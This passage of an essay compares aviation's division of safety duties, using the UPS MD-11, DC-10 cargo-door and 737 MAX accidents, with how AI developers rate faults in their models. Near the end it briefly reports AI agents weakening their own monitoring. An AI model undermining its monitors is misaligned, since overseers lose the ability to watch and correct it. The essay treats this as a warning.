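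This would keep some capable models from being published, which would hurt researchers and companies that can't send their data to a developer's servers. But for the most dangerous abilities, I expect few regulators would accept the alternative, in which the safeguard lasts only until someone decides to remove it. The test would change nothing for most models, because a model that is bad at designing weapons is still bad at it after its refusals are removed.

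A licence can also move the duty to someone less able to perform it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, if a company builds a foreign model into a product for the EU market, the original developer normally counts as the model's provider. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company that brought the model in becomes the provider instead. That company may have no training records and no way to get them. Aviation's rules on transferring a certificate wouldn't let the duty pass to a company in that position.

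When the person who altered a model is anonymous, nobody performs a designer's duties for the change. Organisations could refuse to use such models. EU food law, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a precedent, requires a business to know who supplied each product and whom it went to next. Before using an altered model, a hospital could similarly ask for the name of the modifier, the exact version of the original, a description of the new training data and the results of the developer's tests on both versions. It could then report a problem to the right company, and would know whether a warning about the original applied to its copy.

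## Accidents in which the division of duties failed

A defect report can reach the right company and still not prevent an accident if the company misjudges the defect. Airliners crashed in 1974, 2019 and 2025 because of faults that their designers already knew about. Each time, the regulator had either left the designer to correct the fault or ordered a correction that was too weak.

### UPS Flight 2976

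On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft rose about 30 feet and crashed in an industrial area beyond the runway. The crash killed 15 people, 12 of them on the ground, and injured 23, according to *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026). Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. Boeing has been responsible for the MD-11 since 1997, when it bought the aircraft's designer, McDonnell Douglas.

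The engine hung from a pylon attached to the wing. At the rear attachment, two lugs (metal fittings with a hole through them) held a steel ball inside a ring called a race. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started all the way around a groove inside the race, and the race had split in two. A broken race can load the lugs unevenly until they crack too.

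Boeing first heard of a broken bearing race in 2002, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). That failure had also bent a lug, but investigators found no sign that Boeing put the case through its safety review, which would have brought it to the FAA. In September 2007 a maintenance firm found another broken race, this time with a cracked lug. Boeing reviewed this case and concluded that a broken bearing wouldn't make the lugs fail, that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and that if one lug broke the other would hold.

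Boeing redesigned the bearing to remove the groove and told operators in May 2008 through a service letter, which usually carries routine information and ranks below a service bulletin. The letter described one failure, omitted the cracked lug and called the existing inspections sufficient. Boeing received three more reports within nine months, one of them from UPS, and revised the letter in February 2011. The new version listed four failures on three aircraft and mentioned a check that Boeing had added to the maintenance manual, in which mechanics look for a race sticking out beyond the lugs. It recommended the new bearing as a replacement but still allowed the old one. It again omitted damage to the lugs and stated that a bearing failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition".

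UPS reviewed both letters and decided it didn't need to do anything, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026), which covered the NTSB's hearing in May. One mechanic at ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which maintained the aircraft, had never heard of the 2011 letter.

*UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026) quotes UPS's defence. UPS says it relied on Boeing's statements that the problem didn't endanger flight and that the scheduled inspections were enough. UPS also says Boeing put the new check in the manual but never added it to the approved maintenance schedule, which would have made it compulsory. Greg Raiff, who owns several maintenance companies, told Newsday (2026) that he wouldn't expect any airline to go beyond the manufacturer's programme.

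UPS has a good case on severity, since an airline without the stress calculations can hardly contradict the company that has them. Its case on the inspection is weaker. UPS had already had a bearing problem in its own fleet, and its mechanics already inspected the pylon every 72 months, according to AVweb's report on the NTSB hearing. Adding the bearing to that inspection would have taken little extra work, although the bearing is hard to see without removing the engine. UPS asked only for a corrosion check, according to a vice president of the maintenance firm. The last of these inspections was in 2021, and it is unclear whether the bearing's race had broken by then.

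The NTSB found ten earlier failures on other MD-11s. By Aviation Week's count, seven had been reported to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. The latest, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, had been reported to neither. FAA officials testified that four reports spread over years weren't enough to show a trend, according to Carrier Management (2026).

### An inspection that came too late

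In 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ) Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines wait longer before the first detailed inspection of the lugs, so that they could combine it with other heavy maintenance. Boeing relied on fatigue calculations from the original certification and doesn't seem to have considered the seven bearing failures it knew about. The FAA approved the request in a month without asking for more information, according to Newsday.

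The numbers are easiest to compare in order.

| Take-offs and landings | What they refer to |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | Bearing replacement interval since May 2026 |
| 6,058 | Lowest count among the problems documented from 2002 to 2009 |
| 13,650 | Highest count among those problems |
| 19,900 | Original limit for the detailed inspection |
| 21,043 | The aircraft that crashed |
| 29,260 | Limit after the FAA approved Boeing's request |

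Under the original limit, mechanics would have examined the lugs of the UPS aircraft before the crash. But even that limit was much too late for the bearings. Boeing had known this since 2007, when a bearing broke after 6,058 flights.

At the hearing, Boeing and FAA officials admitted they had misunderstood the danger. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, said that news of the cracked lug in 2007 never reached the review process, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had. Scott Hirsch of Boeing couldn't explain why his predecessors had reviewed some failures and not others. Boeing no longer has the analysis of the 2002 case.

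Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had already issued a bulletin in 1980 calling failures of this kind of race a "safety of flight condition". The bulletin came after a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, lost an engine and crashed in Chicago in 1979, an accident investigators blamed on damage during maintenance. If Guzzetti is right, the original designer had judged the fault serious 31 years before its successor told airlines the opposite.

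Four days after the Louisville crash, the FAA grounded the MD-11. On 14 November it added the DC-10 and the related MD-10 because their pylons are similar. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) covered 167 American aircraft and required inspection and repair by a method that the FAA would approve but did not specify. Inspectors then found displaced races on three more UPS aircraft and a DC-10. UPS retired its 26 MD-11s. In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's plan to return the MD-11 to service, as BSS's *MD-11, aircraft in fatal crash, cleared for US flight once more* (2026) reports, and FedEx resumed flying it.

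The NTSB has not published its final report. In early December 2026, its case page, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), had only the preliminary report and the January update. In its closing remarks at the hearing, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to finish by May 2027. The probable cause and each company's share of the blame have therefore not yet been determined.

### The DC-10 cargo door

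McDonnell Douglas had a much clearer warning about the DC-10's rear cargo door. The door opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. An electric motor closed the latches, and a baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle that slid locking pins into place. The handle wasn't supposed to close unless the latches had closed fully, but the linkage was flexible enough for a strong person to force the handle closed.

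On 12 June 1972, a baggage handler in Detroit used his knee to force shut the handle of the cargo door on American Airlines Flight 96. The door burst open at nearly 12,000 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the cables that controlled the tail. The captain landed with what control he had left, and all 67 people on board survived.

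Within a month the NTSB recommended making it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were fully engaged. It also recommended adding vents between the cabin and hold, so that losing a door wouldn't collapse the floor. FAA staff in California had begun drafting a directive on the door, but the head of the agency, John Shaffer, spoke by telephone with Jackson McGowen, who ran the company's Douglas division. They agreed that the company would correct the door through service bulletins and the FAA would not issue a directive. People later called this the "gentleman's agreement".

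Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the door, thought the planned correction was inadequate. Two weeks after the Windsor incident, he wrote to his managers that he expected more doors to come open over the next twenty years, usually with the loss of the aircraft. His managers didn't pass the warning on, partly because they feared that Convair would have to pay for the changes.

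On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. The cargo door opened a few minutes after take-off, the floor collapsed and cut the control cables, and all 346 people on board died.

This aircraft was still at the factory when McDonnell Douglas issued the bulletin for a plate that would stop anyone forcing the handle. The factory recorded the plate as fitted, but workers had not fitted it. The handler in Paris closed the door without checking the pins through a small window that another bulletin had added, and he couldn't read the instructions beside it, which were in English and Turkish. The French commission of inquiry concluded that the Windsor incident had already revealed the risks and that no effective correction had followed.

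A directive might not have saved this aircraft, since an airline could have trusted the same false record. But the airline would have had a legal duty to establish that its aircraft complied, which would have given someone a reason to open the panel and check. The informal agreement also left the floor unchanged. The FAA ordered changes to the door within weeks of the Paris crash, and in 1975 it required stronger floors or better venting on large airliners.

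Anyone could see without stress calculations that the Windsor incident had nearly been a disaster. But the FAA relied on the designer to judge how urgent the repair was and to keep its promise to carry it out.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated by adding software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

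Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of the software and counteract it within seconds. It therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, and that rating allowed the software to depend on a single sensor.

Pilots' manuals left out MCAS, an omission Boeing had asked the FAA to agree to in March 2016. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn thought MCAS worked only at high speed, but Boeing had extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

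In 2017 Boeing also discovered that the cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing decided that the alert didn't affect safety, planned to fix it in a later software update, and told airlines and the FAA only after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The Indonesian investigators also faulted a Florida repair shop, which had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and Lion Air, which had kept the aircraft in service after the previous night's crew struggled with the same fault.

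On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add a procedure to the flight manual for what pilots should do if the horizontal stabilizer on the tail kept moving by itself. The directive didn't mention MCAS by name or require any software change.

In December, FAA engineers used TARAM, the agency's risk calculation, to estimate that there would be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. The engineers assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail to cope with a false activation. A House of Representatives committee revealed the estimate a year later. The FAA let the MAX keep flying under the revised manual while Boeing rewrote the software.

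Fifteen accidents over the fleet's lifetime implied a low risk in the short term, which helps explain this decision. If Boeing eventually built 4,800 of the aircraft and each flew for thirty years, fifteen accidents would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were in service that winter, so at this rate the chance of another crash within six months was about 2%. But the MAX had entered service only 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and airlines had flown it for fewer than 400 aircraft-years. One accident is weak evidence for a rate, but one so early gave the FAA good reason to doubt that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

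On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor that moves the tail, as the new procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the MAX the next day and EASA did so the day after, without waiting for the United States, the State of Design. The FAA followed on 13 March. By the time it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the software had been changed to compare both sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly.

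### Why everyone relies on the designer

In the MD-11 and MAX cases, the designer rated a fault as less dangerous than it was, and both the operators and the regulator based their own decisions on that rating. An operator's review and a regulator's review are not independent checks if both start from the designer's rating.

The FAA could hardly examine everything itself. According to Aviation Week, Boeing sends it about 4,000 reports a year on safety in service. About half describe possible safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to directives. The FAA can question a report's rating only if Boeing decides to send it the report. Of the ten earlier bearing failures, only two went through Boeing's formal review, as a single case.

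A part's rating can also date from long before a fault appears. During the MD-11's development, the company that supplied the pylon classified the lugs as principal structural elements (PSEs), parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft, but didn't classify the bearing as one. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness told the hearing that a failed bearing could weaken the lugs and that the bearing "should be considered a PSE". If it had been classified as one from the start, engineers would probably have taken the first broken race more seriously.

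American law also lets the designer do some of the regulator's work. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a unit inside a company to approve designs and repairs on the FAA's behalf, although the company pays the unit's staff. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do all this work itself, and the company's specialists usually know the product best. But in 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The arrangement remained in place after both MAX crashes, and the FAA's order grounding the MD-11 allowed Boeing's unit to approve some alternatives to the required repairs.

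The FAA has recently tested one part of this arrangement. It had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft, and from September 2025 it alternated weeks with Boeing. Their quality findings were comparable, so the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing from 20 July. This is a fair way to test inspections that happen every week, but it would be a much weaker test of a judgement like the one on the bearing, which may turn out to be wrong once in twenty years.

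### Reforms since 2020

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. A company applying for an airliner type certificate must now give the FAA safety-critical information about its design, including any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and must update that information as it learns more. The FAA may not delegate certain findings about critical systems until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency also approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work.

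The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, in which a company looks for hazards, estimates their risk, addresses them and checks whether that worked. The FAA's 2024 rule covers companies that both design and build a product, and gives existing ones until 2027 to comply. It also requires a company that finds a hazard to tell whichever other company could address it. The EU introduced a similar requirement for design organisations in 2023.

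Some of these changes would have helped with the MD-11. Each broken race would now count as a separate case, which could prompt the FAA to investigate. Hirsch said that Boeing would also have to report all the early failures it knew about. The law also directly addresses the omissions about MCAS. But a safety management system still depends on someone inside the company rating the hazard, which they can't do if they haven't heard about the failure. The FedEx bearing that nobody reported to Boeing or the FAA broke two years after Congress passed the Act.

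### The case for the system

Flying has nevertheless become very safe under this division of duties. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT (2024) calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes, one died for every 13.7 million, a roughly fortyfold improvement. The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. The next year was deadlier, with 241 people killed aboard an Air India flight and 67 in a collision near Washington, but one bad year doesn't reverse the long-term improvement.

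A defender could add that thousands of ratings a year turn out well and never lead to a hearing. A regulator that second-guessed every rating would be slower and probably make more mistakes, because it knows less about each design than its designer does. Airlines might also have stopped reporting broken parts if the FAA had grounded aircraft over every one.

These figures are good evidence that the whole system works, but they can't separate the contribution of designers' judgement from that of better engines, navigation, training and air traffic control. Passenger statistics also leave out Flight 2976, which carried no passengers and killed most of its victims on the ground. The overall record is a reason to keep the designer in charge of the analysis, although the accidents are a reason to let others see it too.

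### When an AI developer rates its own faults

Frontier AI developers rate faults in their models in much the same way, usually with less evidence. Boeing had a structural analysis of the lugs and was still wrong. OpenAI suggested that its agents' weakening of their own monitoring might be benign, although it couldn't explain the behavior.

Deployers will act on whatever rating they receive. Suppose a developer notifies hospitals that its model sometimes drops a line from long medication lists, and calls this a minor formatting error. A busy hospital will do nothing, as UPS did. If the notice adds that the missing line was a blood thinner in three of the forty known cases, the hospital can disagree with the rating. The developer should send the evidence along with its rating, especially evidence of any damage beyond the original fault.

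It should also state the assumption that makes the fault tolerable. A developer might rate wrong cancellations as minor because a pharmacist confirms each one. A hospital where one pharmacist confirms 340 cancellations a night would know at once that the assumption fails there. Airlines might likewise have questioned how quickly their pilots would recognise a system that the manuals didn't mention.

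Boeing couldn't tear off engines to find out whether a lug would hold, but an AI developer can run a faulty model thousands of times in a simulated hospital and count the patients who would have been harmed. This is better than guessing, although the simulation will miss uses that the developer hasn't thought of.

Outsiders could check the ratings by sampling. If a developer closed 4,000 faults in a year as harmless and had misjudged 1% of them, an evaluator who recognised every mistake and reviewed 200 at random would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. Sampling would therefore expose a careless process, but if only one of the 4,000 faults was dangerous, the evaluator would have a 5% chance of picking it. For that case, it would work better to require a review by someone who didn't make the original rating whenever a fault rated harmless turns up again at another deployer or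 comes with damage that the first analysis ruled out. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to reopen the question of the bearing by early 2009, when it had three new reports, one of which described a deformed lug.
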